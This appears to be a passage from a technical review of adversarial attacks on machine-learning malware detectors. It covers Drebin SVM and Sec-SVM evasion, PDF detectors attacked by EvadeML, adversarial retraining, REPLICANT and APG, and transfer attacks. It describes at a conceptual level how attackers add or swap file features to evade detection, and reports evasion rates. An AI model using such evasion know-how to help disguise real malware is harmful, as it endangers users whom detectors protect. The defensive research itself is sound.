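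Spreading the weights protects a detector only if each extra change is a burden to the attacker. Suppose a malicious file scores 2.5 and must score below zero to evade detection. If the detector has five features that each lower the score by 1, the attacker must add three of them. If it has fifty that each lower the score by 0.1, the attacker must add 26. The weights add up to −5 in both cases, so neither detector stops an attacker who can add as many features as necessary.

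Pierazzi and colleagues showed that adding 26 features may be hardly harder for an attacker than adding three. They attacked an ordinary Drebin SVM and a Sec-SVM with real apps from 2017 and 2018. The attacker knew all the weights but could only add to the apps. Before the attack, the ordinary SVM detected 5,330 of 5,952 malicious test apps (89.5%) and Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (69.0%). Excluding apps on which the program-analysis software crashed, the attack always evaded both detectors. Sec-SVM had not been tuned against this attack. It forced the attacker to add more features, but the altered apps were still mostly ordinary in size and complexity, and altering one usually took less than 100 seconds.

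The loss of 20 points in clean detection is surprising, because Pierazzi and colleagues had set Sec-SVM's limit so that AUC would fall by at most 2%. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random malicious file above a random legitimate one. It averages over all possible thresholds, so it can fall only slightly even when detection drops sharply at the threshold in use. Sec-SVM may also have raised fewer false alarms at its threshold, in which case the detection rates alone overstate its disadvantage.

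### Feature-space training against real PDF files

Most adversarial training of detectors simulates attacks by changing features directly. Tong and colleagues tested whether this also protects against changes to real PDF files. They used four detectors, all SVMs with Gaussian kernels. SL2013 and Hidost use binary features that describe how a file's objects are linked. PDFRate uses 135 features of a file's content and metadata, and the fourth detector is a version of PDFRate that records only whether each feature is zero.

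Their main attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a file and runs the result in an isolated environment to check that it is still malicious. They retrained each detector in two ways, once on simulated feature changes and once on files made by EvadeML. In both cases they kept the examples from every round, as in the framework of Li and colleagues. The table gives the share of 100 malicious test files that EvadeML failed to disguise.

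| Detector | Before retraining | After feature-space retraining | After retraining on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFRate, binary features | 100% | 100% | none needed |

Feature-space retraining helped all three vulnerable detectors but left a large gap on SL2013 and Hidost. The last column shows an easier test, because the training and test attacks were the same. With only 100 files, the difference between 96% and 100% means little.

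On unaltered files, the AUC stayed near or above 99% for every detector. However, feature-space retraining noticeably lowered Hidost's detection rate at false alarm rates below 1%, and PDFRate's at rates below 1.5%. Retraining on EvadeML caused almost no such drop. This range is the one that matters in practice, because a mail server that scans 10,000 legitimate files a day would raise 100 false alarms at a rate of 1%.

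Tong and colleagues traced the gap to features that malware needs to work, which they call conserved features. The simulated attacker could remove these features, but a real one could not. Training on such a simulation probably makes a detector rely less on the evidence that a real attacker has to leave in place. When they prevented the simulated attacker from changing conserved features and retrained the detectors, robustness rose from 62% to 87% on SL2013 and from 70% to 100% on Hidost. Detection on clean data at low false alarm rates also improved.

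Finding the conserved features takes knowledge of the malware. SL2013 had eight, but a linear SVM with an L1 penalty strong enough to leave eight features kept only three of them, and it was easy to evade. Holding fixed only the features related to JavaScript, as an expert might, gave 100% robustness on SL2013 but 53% on Hidost. A detector that used only conserved features withstood every EvadeML attack, but at a false alarm rate of 4% it missed 11% of unaltered malware.

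The binary version of PDFRate needed no adversarial training to withstand EvadeML. Schmidt and colleagues had found a similar benefit from thresholding the pixels of digit images. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), which tested detectors with eight attacks on 200 malicious files, also reports that the choice of features had a large effect. A nearest-neighbour classifier with a common set of features failed on every file, but with hand-chosen features it withstood all eight attacks on 93.5% of the files.

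### Is a simulated attack good enough?

The results for SL2013 and Hidost suggest that feature-space training misses real attacks. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) reached the same conclusion with an SVM that used Drebin's features. Retraining the SVM on simulated feature changes did not adequately protect it against three kinds of altered apps. Retraining on the altered apps themselves did, with little loss on clean data, but each retrained SVM was strong against the kind of attack it had trained on.

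Tong and colleagues also found that detectors retrained on EvadeML were still vulnerable to other attacks. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, evaded most of these detectors every time, but it never evaded detectors retrained on simulated changes with the conserved features fixed. MalGAN changed features rather than files, though Tong and colleagues argue that its additions would be easy to make. Another attack exploited a bug in the way PDFRate reads files. It cut the robustness of the detector retrained on EvadeML to about 30%, while the one retrained on ordinary feature changes stayed at 100%.

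Training on real attack examples therefore protects well against the attack that produced them, and training on simulated changes can protect against a wider range of attacks. The 100% figures are upper limits, because these are kernel SVMs and a better search might still find an attack that succeeds.

For a linear detector, the sensible compromise is to simulate attacks in feature space but allow only changes that an attacker could make to the file. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) did this in *REPLICANT* for seven Android malware detectors, including a linear SVM and Sec-SVM, using 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024. Their attackers could add pieces of code from legitimate apps, and the researchers had worked out in advance which features each piece would add.

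They compared two attacks, using both for training and for testing. APG, from the work of Pierazzi and colleagues, always adds the piece that lowers the score most. REPLICANT learns by trial and error, trying many combinations. Before retraining, versions of both attacks that had access to a similar detector but not the target's weights evaded the linear SVM 99% of the time and Sec-SVM at least 98% of the time. The table shows the results after 15 rounds of retraining, when the attackers had full knowledge of the target. The F1 score, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, is for unaltered apps in the first month after training.

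| Detector | Attack used in training | F1 on clean apps | Evasion by REPLICANT | Evasion by APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | none | 81.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Linear SVM | APG | 80.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Linear SVM | REPLICANT | 73.7% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| Sec-SVM | none | 78.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Sec-SVM | APG | 68.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Sec-SVM | REPLICANT | 60.8% | 8.9% | 9.3% |

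Training the linear SVM on APG examples failed to protect it even against APG. McFadden and colleagues explain that this attack reuses a small set of additions, so each round of retraining covers only a few of the ways to evade the detector. After 15 rounds, the attacker could still evade it in other ways. The SVM's clean F1 score barely changed, which is consistent with the model itself having hardly changed. Training on REPLICANT's more varied examples cut evasion to about 10% under both attacks but lowered F1 by 8 points. An exact penalty for additions would cover every combination from the start, but the comparison does not include one.

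The evasion rates cover only malware that all seven detectors caught before the attack, so an evasion rate of 10% doesn't mean that a detector stops 90% of malware. The detectors also missed a lot of malware that nobody had altered to evade them. McFadden and colleagues give a misclassification rate of 63.8% for malware from 2022.

Even additions chosen at random from the list evaded the original linear SVM 74% of the time and Sec-SVM 54% of the time within twenty attempts. By contrast, Fawzi and colleagues had found that random noise was nearly harmless to a linear classifier of digits. The results probably differ because all the additions come from legitimate apps, so most of them push the score in the same direction.

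Training on simulated attacks protects a detector only against the changes the simulation includes. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors on half of the available additions. REPLICANT evaded them 8.7% of the time on average when it was limited to the same half. Letting it use all the additions raised that rate to 91.3%, which removed nearly all the protection. These are averages over all seven detectors, so the linear SVM may have done better or worse.

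Routine updates can also undo the protection from adversarial training. As apps changed over three years, updating the hardened detectors on new apps raised the average evasion rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding newly attacked examples to each update kept it at 0.6%. The attackers in this experiment did not adapt to the updated detectors, so all three figures are optimistic.

### Attacks built on another model

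How well an attack built on a substitute model transfers to a linear detector depends on the angle θ between the two weight vectors. An L2 attack of size ε, built on the substitute, lowers the target's score by

ε‖w‖₂ cos θ

where w is the target's weight vector. The attack loses nothing if the two vectors point the same way and has no effect if they are perpendicular. Demontis and colleagues returned to the subject in 2019 in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. As McFadden and colleagues summarise it, that work attributes successful transfer to the alignment of the two models' gradients and boundaries.

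Regularisation affects the alignment. Suppose that the target's weights are tilted by an angle a from the line between the two class means, that the substitute's are tilted by b, and that the two tilts are in unrelated directions. Let G be half the distance between the class means, with the boundary halfway between them. To move an input from its class mean to the target's boundary, an attacker needs an L2 budget of

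- G cos a, if the attacker knows the target's weights
- G / cos b, if the attacker uses the substitute

Tanay and Griffin's SVMs had a tilt of 4° with strong regularisation and 83° with weak regularisation. An attacker who knows the weights of the weakly regularised SVM needs a budget of only 0.12G. A transferred attack needs about G if the substitute is strongly regularised and 8.2G if it is weakly regularised, so a strongly regularised substitute is far more useful to the attacker. The target's regularisation greatly affects the budget needed by an attacker who knows the weights, but it doesn't affect the budget needed for a transferred attack.

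That calculation depends on the tilts being unrelated, and the Drebin experiments suggest that they often are not. Demontis and colleagues tested two attackers with their own collection of apps. One trained a substitute SVM. The other weighted each feature by the difference between its frequency in malware and in legitimate apps, which gives the line between the class means. If the tilts were unrelated, the second attack should have transferred best, but it was the less effective of the two. SVMs trained on different apps therefore probably tilt in some of the same directions. The L2 calculation applies only loosely here, though, because the attacker was limited by the number of features changed. Sec-SVM remained harder to evade than the ordinary SVM when the attacker had only a substitute.

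Transfer is also a poor test of a detector, because real attackers can try again. McFadden and colleagues took altered apps that had evaded a substitute detector and submitted them to a target of the same type, trained on different apps. The apps evaded the target 59.4% of the time, averaged over seven types of detector. When REPLICANT could adjust each app in response to the target's classifications, it succeeded 96.6% of the time within twenty attempts. Across all combinations of substitute and target, including those with different model types and features, the transferred apps succeeded 43.3% of the time and the adaptive attack 78.8%. The adaptive attack overtook the transferred one within about three attempts.
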